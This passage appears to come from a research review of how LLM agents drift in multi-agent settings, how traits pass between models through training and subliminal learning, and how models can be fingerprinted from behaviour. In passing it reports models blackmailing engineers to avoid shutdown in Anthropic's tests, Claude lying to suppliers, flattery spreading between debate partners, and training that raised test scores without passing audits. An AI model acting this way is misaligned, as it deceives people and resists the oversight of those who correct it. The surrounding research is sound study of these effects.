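Grok and Qwen appear twice in the list of pairings, which gives a small check on repeatability. Qwen's dominance was 0.23 in one entry and 0.26 in the other, and contraction was 9 and 12 per cent, respectively. In other pairings, it is less certain which model dominates. When Ko and Geiping averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before comparing them, instead of comparing topic by topic, the dominant model changed in 7 of the 17 pairings.

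The pull can be positive without any influence, because where a debate ends is partly luck. If A's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from B's, A's next debate will probably end closer to B's, whoever its partner is. If one model's debates were split into three batches labelled A, B and "mixed", the average pull would be 0.5, even though no other model had taken part. This bias is smaller when the two models are far apart or when A's debates end in similar places. It could account for some or even most of Claude Haiku's pull of 0.266, in which case Haiku is even more resistant than it looks.

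Contraction avoids this problem because luck affects both of the distances it compares. Its weakness is that two replies in the same conversation tend to resemble each other because they share subject matter, even if neither model has changed its style.

Ko and Geiping did allow for ordinary variation when they measured sideways movement, which is movement neither towards the partner nor away from it. Sideways movement exceeded what would be expected from differences between topics by only 0.065 of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints. A pair of models therefore seldom ended up anywhere very new, which suggests that self-play reveals something about how models behave with others.

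Specific habits also spread from models to their partners. Compared with self-play, partners of Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and partners of GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini Flash Lite flattered more. Flattery was the trait on which models drifted in opposite directions during debates, so a model's direction on this trait may depend partly on its partner.

### From three agents to ten thousand

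The number of agents can matter even if they all run on the same model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, with a variant of the naming game that Tanaka used. Agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings.

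Calling a language model for every meeting would have been too expensive, so Flint and colleagues first measured how likely each model was to pick each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of memory. They then simulated groups whose agents chose words according to these probabilities. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B.

Interaction strengthened some of the models' initial preferences, reversed others, and created new ones. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of GPT-4o agents favoured "African". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay".

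The second result is possible because a model that is neutral at the start need not stay neutral. For example, a hypothetical model might pick each of two words half the time when its memory is empty, but pick the first word 60 per cent of the time after a meeting in which the two agents chose differently. A test of its first choice would miss this bias, but a group would amplify it. In the simpler naming game that Flint and colleagues used for comparison, an agent's bias does not depend on its memory, so groups can only strengthen a bias that already exists.

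As in Tanaka's experiments, larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Single-agent tests can also make different models look alike. When tested alone, all four models had nearly the same initial preference between "her" and "his", yet groups of Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". The game is far simpler than a town, and the choice of pronoun has no consequences, but these results show that a group does not always move in the direction its members initially prefer.

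### Mixed groups that agree and mixed groups that don't

Unlike Flint and colleagues, *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) mixed different models in groups of ten agents that had to settle on a shared label. All-Yi groups reached agreement in all 18 settings tested, and all-TinyLlama groups in 17 of 18. But when two Yi agents joined eight agents running on Qwen and TinyLlama, the eight settled on "sol" and the two on "vel". This happened in all three repeat runs under three different rules for who talks to whom.

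People often mix models to get more variety, and *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) found evidence that this works. Over 208 runs, agents in mixed groups developed more distinct patterns of behaviour than agents in single-model groups, and isolated agents developed almost none. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) compared mixing models with giving copies of one model different personas. Personas made agents change their minds more often, but mostly back and forth, whereas mixing models shifted the beliefs of the whole population. Some of the models in that study were specialists with different training, so mixing general-purpose models may have a smaller effect.

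Mixed groups gain little on other measures. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested mixed teams on writing code, hiring and peer review, and the failures of single-model teams persisted. For example, one hostile evaluator's bias still spread through the hiring team. Kong and colleagues compared three mixed runs with nine single-model runs. Late in the conversations, the mixed groups were less varied in meaning than the Phi-4 groups and not clearly more varied than the DeepSeek-V3 groups. Agents can take on different roles in a group and still share blind spots and end up talking about the same few things.

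### Do models favour their own family?

A mixed population might also split along family lines. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had models play a game based on the television show *Survivor*. Seven players talk in private, make speeches and vote out one player in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the remaining two. Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models and gave the players anonymous names.

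When the finalists came from different developers, a player was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own developer than players from other developers were. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.7 to 11.8 points. The size of the preference varied:

| Developer | Extra support from its own models | p |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15.7 points | below 0.001 |
| Google | 10.4 points | 0.13 |
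| xAI | 7.5 points | 0.12 |
| Anthropic | 3.7 points | 0.18 |

Only OpenAI's figure is clearly above zero. Google's could be anything from slightly negative to larger than OpenAI's, so the table does not show that favouritism is limited to GPT models.

The names didn't reveal who the finalists were, so the voters must have responded to what the finalists said or did. They might have recognised a familiar style, or they might have found their own way of arguing convincing when another player used it, without knowing who was who.

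Even a moderate preference can change who wins. If each juror would otherwise be equally likely to choose either finalist, and two of the five have a 15.7-point preference for one of them, that finalist wins 62 per cent of the time instead of 50. Murphy notes that such preferences undermine the game's ranking, which assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin, some of which may come from the other OpenAI models in the pool.

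Murphy measured one vote at the end of each game, so this is a difference between models rather than drift. But in a town where agents vote on grants every few days, the same preference could gradually move credits towards the largest family.

### The same rule among different neighbours

Each agent in Flint and colleagues' simulations follows a fixed table determined by its model, but the direction in which a group moves also depends on the group's size. A model can therefore have a stable way of responding and still drift in different directions in different populations. This could be true of the Claude and Grok agents in the mixed town, and of the fixed strategies that produced changing cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma.

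Alternatively, company may change how an agent responds to the same treatment. Emergence World's logs could help decide between the two explanations. Researchers could find every time someone punched or robbed a Grok agent and compare how often it hit back in each town. If the rate was the same in both towns, the fall in crime came from having different neighbours. If Grok agents hit back less often in the mixed town, and less often as the days passed, their neighbours had probably changed how they responded.

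If models do follow stable rules, those rules should predict how a mixed group behaves. *Physics of Agents* (2026) tried something similar with 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the same 32 personas in each half. A fitted rule for how agents update their answers predicted the next step on new questions with a balanced accuracy of 80 to 82 per cent, a score that gives each possible answer equal weight. But the rule was fitted to the mixed group's behaviour on other questions. Predicting a mixed group from single-model groups would be harder, because some situations arise only in mixed groups. For example, a group of Yi agents that always reaches agreement can't show how Yi responds to a Qwen majority that keeps using another word.

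## What training lineage explains

If a model does respond to others by a stable rule, the rule comes from its training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of how a chosen character would answer. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that score well. They may also use distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of another model, called the teacher.

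Any of these could give a family its own direction of drift, and so could plain capability. Each cause predicts a different pattern of resemblance:

| Possible main cause | Models that should drift alike | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Models trained on the same text, whoever made them | Models with the same base drift differently after different post-training |
| Character training | Versions trained towards the same character, even on different base models | The direction survives when the developer rewrites the character |
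| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Models rewarded on similar tasks, mainly in environments like those tasks | The direction is already there before this stage |
| Imitation of a teacher | Student and teacher, even if different companies made them | Students of different teachers drift alike |
| Capability | Equally able models from any family | Equally able models drift differently |

Differences in capability can explain drift without any inheritance. The GPT-5-mini agents in Emergence World seem to have died because they managed their energy badly, and a weak model from any developer might have done the same. If a family drifts one way only because its models are weak, the drift should stop once they improve.

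If lineage matters, models from the same family should drift more alike than models from different families. Few studies allow that comparison. Szeider tested two models each from OpenAI and Anthropic, but whether the Anthropic pair matched depends on how finely one sorts the runs. Ko and Geiping tested two Claude and two GPT models, and the two GPT models drew closest together when paired. Kong and colleagues found that two OpenAI models moved in opposite directions. Andon Labs has followed many Claude and GPT versions, but mostly reports what they did over a whole run.

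Two families with two versions each are too few to rule out chance. Four versions can be sorted into pairs in only three ways, so the true families would be the best match by luck one time in three. Two versions from each of four families can be paired in 105 ways, and a perfect match would have a p-value of about 0.01. At five runs per version, that study would need 40 runs.

### Traits that pass through numbers

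Some of the clearest evidence of inheritance comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A researcher prompts a teacher model to love cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes any answer that contains anything else. The researcher then trains a student, the same model without the prompt, on the remaining numbers and asks it for its favourite animal. The student often says "cat", although there was no mention of cats in its training data.

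The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. One student answered "cat" 87 per cent of the time.

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect this when teacher and student start from the same weights. Here is a simplified version. Let w be the starting weights and w + u the teacher's weights, where u is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Ju, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

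step = η × JᵀJu

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

u · step = η × |Ju|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the training text is about, imitating the teacher never moves the student away from the teacher's change. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee no longer holds.

Many experiments give the teacher a special prompt instead of changing its weights, so the argument doesn't cover them directly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt works much like adding a fixed direction to the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The student learns an approximation of that direction.

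Researchers also disagree about which features of the numbers carry the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced a biased teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only how often each number came first in an answer. These random lists still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo, another set of open models. The order of the numbers probably matters more in OLMo.

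### How much must teacher and student share?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different bases. Tang and colleagues tested this more finely, with models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They compared each student's probability of naming the target animal with that of control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher:

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
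|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely lead more than about 4 per cent of students to beat every control. The share was higher in every row, so some transfer took place in each, but it was far weaker between different models. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models came after training so long that the students had become worse at ordinary text.

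Results from larger models are similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tests a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student with the same base model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter counting by training on those answers. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for its control.

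A student can also learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry much more information than the tokens alone. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher passed on more than a teacher with the student's own base model did. This may simply be because the probabilities include those for animal names. When the researchers removed the animal names from training, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

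These results support two of the predictions in the table at the start of this section. Imitation can pass on traits that nobody put in the text, and does so much more easily when the models share a base. A new version trained on its predecessor's outputs may therefore keep some of the old habits even if the developer filters the data. How much it keeps depends on training details that companies rarely publish. In Feng and colleagues' cat experiment, the student that reached 87 per cent was trained using a low-rank adapter, a very small set of added weights. A student with all its weights trained on the same data reached 3 per cent. Feng and colleagues found that full training also transfers the trait when there is far more data, contrary to Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that the whole effect depends on such adapters.

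The prompt also matters. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. When the student was tested with the same prompt, 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourites mentioned wolves. The figure was 0.9 per cent with Qwen's default prompt and 13 per cent with no prompt, not far above the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. An inherited trait could therefore be obvious in one scaffold but not appear in another.

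None of these experiments followed agents over time, so they don't show whether a student that shares its teacher's favourite animal also drifts like its teacher. Even weak inheritance could matter in a long run, though. In the made-up feedback loop from the first section, a tendency settles at ten times the size of the push behind it.

### Family trees drawn from outputs

Another way to study inheritance is to ask whether related models produce similar text. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. Biologists compare populations by how often variants of a gene occur in each. In PhyloLM, a model takes the place of a population, a prompt takes the place of a gene, and the possible continuations are its variants. The similarity of models A and B is

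S = Σ P(A) × P(B) / √(Σ P(A)² × Σ P(B)²)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that each model gives to a continuation, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S.

Suppose the only prompt is "The cat sat on the". Model A continues with "mat" 80 per cent of the time and "floor" 20 per cent, while model B picks each half the time. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The bottom is √(0.68 × 0.5), or about 0.58. Similarity is then 0.86 and distance 0.15. Yax and colleagues used 128 prompts, sampled 32 continuations for each, and used a standard algorithm to turn the distances into a tree.

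The method recovered the true family tree of five Mistral 7B descendants whose makers had disclosed their ancestry. With prompts taken from computer code, it got the branches right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, most families formed clusters. OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model were mixed together even though they come from three different organisations. All three had trained on versions of the same web archive. Chat models were harder to place because their providers add hidden text to each prompt.

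Capability complicates these trees. The same distances predicted about half of the variation in models' benchmark scores, so models may sit close together partly because they are equally good. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, found a way to separate the two. They gave 32 open models 250 unfinished statements of fact, listed the 20 most likely next tokens for each, and divided the number of tokens on both models' lists by the number on either. Two lists with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. They then subtracted the overlap that the same two models showed on mismatched prompts:

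| Relationship | Pairs | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| A model and the base it came from | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models trained on the same text were as similar to each other as a model was to its own base. Each of those figures comes from only three pairs, but results from other organisations' models support the same conclusion. RWKV and Pythia have different kinds of architecture but were trained on the same text, and their overlap was 0.43, compared with 0.15 for unrelated models. Shared ability is unlikely to explain why two Pythia models of different sizes already had an overlap of 0.25 after 0.7 per cent of their training, because at that point the correct answer was among their top 20 tokens for only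 2 per cent of the factual prompts.

Pretraining data therefore have a lasting effect on the probabilities a model assigns to words, and this effect survives distillation. Wu and colleagues included five Qwen and Llama models that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1, and in every case the original base was among the two most similar candidates. But two models that complete sentences about geography in similar ways can still differ in how often they steal or make laws when running a town.

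Models can produce similar outputs without sharing an ancestor. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compared models' weights and could tell true descendants from models that had only learned to behave alike. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa and Sakuma, 2026) describes a method that uses only the probabilities models give to chosen texts and also infers which model is the parent and which the child. Lineage trees could help researchers decide which models to compare for drift, since a family name is only a rough guide to ancestry.

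### Two Mistral models, one step apart

One result does link a model family to drift over a run. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) ran open models as tool-selecting agents and recorded the step at which a drift score first passed 0.20. Mistral 7B passed it at step 157 in all three runs. In Fernandez's earlier work, the larger Mistral Small 3.1 passed it at step 156 on average. Fernandez takes this as a sign that the timing depends on a model's architecture, not its size.

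The match between the two Mistral models looks less impressive beside the other models' results. Llama passed the threshold at step 151, Qwen at 154 and DeepSeek at 160, so four families, including Mistral, passed within nine steps of one another. Google's Gemma took 264 steps, and OpenAI's gpt-oss did not pass within 500. Measurements of a single model can also differ by more than the two Mistral models do. In a second experiment at the same temperature, Llama passed at step 155, closer to either Mistral model's result than to its own earlier 151.

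The score measures how far a model has moved, so two models could pass 0.20 at the same time after moving in opposite directions. Fernandez hypothesizes that the timing comes mainly from an escalation procedure written into the prompt. If so, the results may reflect the prompt more than Mistral.

### The assistant that most developers train

Developers seem to aim for much the same character when they train their models, although character training is an obvious place to look for differences between families. Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, compared nine models from nine developers on 144 traits. In each of 10,256 trials per model, they told the model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, and a judge worked out which it had adopted. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They used the base version of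 GLM-4.5 Air as the judge to limit any bias from post-training.

All nine models favoured traits such as "systematic" and "analytical" over "poetic" or "playful". The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.763. The models differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking, many of which concern style. Grok, Qwen and Mistral's model favoured the creative ones more than the other models did.

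The two most closely correlated models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906), came from rival companies. GPT-5.1 was less correlated with its own predecessor, GPT-4o (0.831). Krishna and colleagues think the two GPT models probably share a base, in which case most of the difference between them comes from later training. "Poetic" fell from 29th place in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, and "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. This is good evidence that post-training can greatly change a model's character within one family. The survey covered only single replies, though, so it describes where models start.

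Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at what happens next. They had Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each model's activations while it played each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary replies. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

axis = average for ordinary replies − average over all roles

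In all three models, this axis lay close to the direction along which the roles varied most. Evaluators and consultants were at the Assistant's end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. The roles' positions along that main direction had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models.

The researchers then tracked the models' positions on the axis through conversations of up to 15 turns with a simulated user. The models stayed near the Assistant's end in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The three models came from different developers but drifted in the same direction on the same subjects, with each of three simulated users.

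Some of this movement may depend little on the model's own past. The latest user message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in a reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. A user who keeps pressing an AI about its inner life will keep getting replies from that part of the axis. In self-play the latest message comes from another copy of the model, so a slightly odd reply may draw out an odder one. That could help explain the "spiritual bliss" of Claude Opus 4, although Lu and colleagues didn't test Claude.

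The models differed more in where they ended up than in the direction they moved. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the Assistant's end, Qwen most often claimed to be a human, sometimes with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma mostly took on nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma turned to mystical, theatrical prose. Because the researchers tested one model per developer, these differences could come from the specific version or from the model family.

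Much of the axis seems to come from pretraining. When the researchers pushed base models towards its Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists or consultants and less often mentioned a religious purpose. If so, pretraining would give models from different developers a similar range of characters, and post-training would place each model at one end of it. Models that leave the Assistant character for the same reason should then start off in similar directions, whichever company made them.

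### Alignment training in new situations

A simulated town or a radio station is unlike most of what developers train models on. Character training can give a model family its own direction of drift in these environments only if the character carries over to situations the training never covered.

Anthropic tested models on fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company thinks the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Other developers' models also misbehaved in the test, as one would expect if the cause is text that most companies train on.

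In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to reduce misconduct in older Claude models. Training on cases much like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the model's own misconduct on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why.

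Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closer to isolating a cause. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents that discuss how the model should behave. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on earlier. Midtraining, which outsiders rarely hear about, can therefore change what a model learns from alignment training.

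Whether a character carries over seems to depend on how the developer trains it, since Kutasov and colleagues found that it did with some kinds of training but not others. Two Claude versions could share a character in ordinary chat and behave quite differently in a town.

Even a single model's character depends on what it is doing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 3,200 scenarios that measure 20 patterns of behaviour, such as risk-taking and obedience. The profiles were very stable within one kind of situation, with a correlation of 0.933 between two halves of the scenarios. The correlation fell to 0.63 between situations where the model decides for itself and ones that involve a task. The researchers tested several sizes from each family, so their data could also show whether models in the same family start out alike.

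### Large changes within one family

Models from the same family can differ more than models from rival families. In the personality survey, GPT-5.1 was closer to Claude Haiku 4.5 than to GPT-4o. Behavior can also change from one version to the next. Andon Labs found that Claude's lies to suppliers disappeared in one version and came back in the next, and the lab's Gemini radio station dropped an 84-day routine within days of a version change.

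If a family drifts in a stable direction despite such changes, the cause must be something that new training doesn't change. The most likely sources are pretraining data and a shared base model. If the developer rebuilds both, new models will inherit little from earlier ones except by being trained to imitate them.

### What rival families have in common

Models from different developers also resemble one another, which makes any family resemblance harder to interpret. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. The average similarity between two models' answers was between 71 and 82 per cent, on a scale where identical texts score 100 per cent. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes,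 but they couldn't test either because companies keep their training private.

Some of this similarity comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as convergence. Answers in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so a real effect may remain. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers mentioned a river. Nobody knows how unusual that is without a matching set of human answers.

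If two Claude versions drift the same way, that is weak evidence of a family direction, because two models from different companies might have done the same, as Gemma, Qwen and Llama did on the Assistant Axis.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The studies above either change one part of training and measure short answers, or follow models over long runs without controlling their training. No study seems to change one part of a model's training and then follow the resulting agents in an open environment for many days.

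A simple version would give two base models each of two characters and run all four combinations in the same town. Suppose that thefts per day change as follows between the first week and the second:

| | Cautious character | Bold character |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | −1 | +3 |
| Base B | 0 | +4 |

In these invented results, changing the character adds 4 thefts a day with either base, and changing the base adds 1 with either character, so character training has four times the effect of the base. Real results might be messier. For example, the bold character might lead to theft with only one of the bases. Running each of the four combinations five times would take 20 runs. Li and colleagues' method is one way to make the characters.

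Reinforcement learning needs a different test, because its effects may appear only after a model has worked on similar tasks. Researchers could save copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning and run both in the same town. If the later copy drifts in a new direction even when its scaffold handles basic upkeep, the change is less likely to come from greater skill at routine tasks.

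Activation capping would test whether a shift in character causes the drift. Lu and colleagues developed the technique, which stops a model's activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end of the axis. It cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. If a town of capped models drifted in the same way as a town of uncapped ones, something else would probably be the cause.

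Researchers can already test the effect of imitation with the five students of DeepSeek's R1 that Wu and colleagues examined, which are publicly available and have Qwen or Llama bases. Running each student alongside its base and R1 would show whether it drifts like its base or like its teacher.

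## Identifying a model from its behaviour

If training leaves traces in a model's behaviour, an observer may be able to tell from how an agent acts which model it uses. A set of observable features that makes this possible is called a fingerprint.

Customers who use a model over the internet can't see which model answers them, so a provider or reseller could switch to a cheaper one and keep the old name. Identifying a model from its behaviour could help customers detect the switch. It could also help a company check a supplier's claim about what its product runs on, or help an investigator find out which model was behind an agent that nobody admits to operating. Drift researchers could use it to detect a silent swap halfway through a long run, which would otherwise look like drift.

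Some model swaps are easy to detect. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a simulated downgrade from the Chinese model GLM-5.3 to GPT-4o mini, with the label left unchanged. Models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so an auditor can send fixed prompts and compare the token counts with an earlier record. The counts matched exactly before the switch and differed by −7 to 23 tokens afterwards. A mismatch shows that something changed but doesn't identify the new model, and the test works only if the service reports token counts.

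In closed-set identification, the observer picks from a list of candidates known to include the right model. In open-set identification, the right model may not be on the list. This is harder, and it is usually what an audit needs, because a dishonest supplier can use a model the auditor has never tested.

### What gives a model away

Four studies identified agents mainly by what they did. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) recorded browser agents as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared public records of coding agents fixing real software bugs. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents small tasks designed to bring out differences. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) provoked errors in agents' tool calls and recorded how the agents repaired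 them.

| Study | Candidates | Scaffolds | Classifier | Closed-set result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | 1 in the main test | Many small decision trees (XGBoost) | 73–79% (average F1) | 7% |
| Oderinwale | 10 agents, probably 9 in this test | 4, mixed together | Probe on patterns of actions | 86% | 11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 models | 3, tested separately | Mixture of bell curves | 91–99% | 4% |
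| Zhao and colleagues | 6 models | 1 | Markov chains | 96% | 17% |

The classifiers had different amounts of evidence for each decision, so these results aren't a ranking of methods. Lugoloobi's classifier used one browsing session, Wang's used six short coding runs, and Zhao's used the responses to 50 probes. With a single probe, Zhao's classifier was 65 per cent accurate.

In the browser study, Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models without using special tasks. A script in each web page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing, and the researchers turned each session into 41 numbers for a classifier. They report F1, a score that is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's sessions and is usually right when it names that model. On every task, F1 was above 70 per cent for most models, and the average was about ten times chance. The paper's headline figure of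 96 per cent is for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one task. The lowest score was 45 per cent, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a shopping task.

Timing was the strongest clue, especially how long an agent paused and how much its pauses varied. When the researchers added random delays between actions, a classifier trained on ordinary sessions did much worse. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the lost performance by relying more on what the agent did, such as where it clicked and which keys it pressed.

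Pauses could also depend on the computers that serve a model rather than on the model itself. To check this, the researchers ran three open models on two serving programs, then trained the classifier on data from one program and tested it on data from the other. F1 was still 83 to 84 per cent, and 70 to 73 per cent with the timing features removed, compared with 33 per cent by chance. They did not vary the hardware or its location.

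The coding studies looked at working habits. Wang and colleagues used three pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differed in one condition. In one pair, the agent has to fix a function that checks for even numbers, and in the changed version the first test run fails with a temporary error. The agent may rerun the test, look for the cause, or edit code that was correct. In another pair, the changed version includes a test that contradicts the user's instructions. This pair was the most informative, since removing it lowered identification accuracy from 95 to 88 per cent.

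Agents can reach the same result in recognisably different ways. Given a simple bug in how blank text was handled, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before replying, and MiniMax M3 inspected related code and ran the tests. In Oderinwale's records, Claude 4's most distinctive habit was reading one file straight after another, which made up 60 per cent of its transitions between actions. The classifier did almost as well on bugs it had not seen in training, so it had not just memorised which actions suit which bug.

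Zhao and colleagues asked agents to copy awkward strings, some with invisible characters, into a tool that accepts only strictly formatted input. Models that divide text into tokens differently tend to make different mistakes. The tool then returns an error and the agent tries again, which produces a sequence of repairs. A Markov chain estimates how likely each model is to produce that sequence, on the assumption that each repair depends only on the first error and the repair just before it:

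P(sequence) = P(first result) × P(repair 1 | first result) × P(repair 2 | repair 1, first result) × …

The first result alone identified the model 67 per cent of the time. It could not distinguish Llama-3-8B from Llama-3-70B, or the two sizes of Qwen-2.5 from each other, because the models in each pair divide text identically. Counting repairs while ignoring their order raised overall accuracy to 77 per cent, and using their order raised it to 96 per cent. The smaller Llama often cut the string short and failed again, whereas the larger one more often rewrote the problem character in a form the tool could read.

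### Model or scaffold?

An agent's behavioural fingerprint depends partly on its scaffold. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran six models in two browser scaffolds. Classifiers trained and tested in the same scaffold had F1 scores between 80 and 83 per cent. When they were trained in one scaffold and tested in the other, F1 fell to between 10 and 21 per cent, close to the 17 per cent expected by chance. Training on sessions from both scaffolds raised it to between 74 and 81 per cent. An observer can therefore identify models across several scaffolds, but only after collecting labelled examples from each.

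The fingerprints also depended on the task and the website. A classifier trained on one Wikipedia task and tested on another scored 41 or 50 per cent, and one trained on Amazon and tested on Wikipedia scored 26 per cent. These scores are still above chance for 14 models, unlike the results across scaffolds.

Oderinwale's figure of 86 per cent is harder to interpret because some agents differed in scaffold as well as model. The stated chance level of 11.1 per cent implies nine candidates, so the test probably left out the tenth agent, a student model that had learned from Claude 3.7's work. Three of the remaining nine each used a scaffold that no other agent used. One of these scaffolds, Agentless, follows such a fixed procedure that its agent always produced the same pattern of actions. A classifier could identify those three agents from their scaffolds alone. If it always did so correctly,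 it must have been right about 78 per cent of the time on the other six, which shared a scaffold. That is still far above the 17 per cent expected from guessing among six.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by building separate references for each of their three scaffolds, so differences between scaffolds could not help the classifier. Their method requires the auditor to know and control the scaffold, and they did not test unknown ones. Zhao and colleagues also kept the scaffold fixed, so their result separates models. But nobody knows whether the same repair patterns would appear in another scaffold.

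Researchers may eventually be able to correct for a scaffold's effect. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) placed 100 open-weight models on a map without running them as agents. They used recorded histories of agents at work and measured the probability each model assigned to the next action. They then subtracted each model's average log-probability so that its general confidence would not affect its position.

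Suppose model A gives two recorded actions log-probabilities of −1 and −3. Subtracting their average, −2, gives A the coordinates 1 and −1. Model B gives the actions −2 and −4, which also become 1 and −1, so B is at the same point as A even though it gives both actions lower probabilities. Model C gives −3 and −1, which become −1 and 1. C is far from both A and B because it gives the second action the higher probability.

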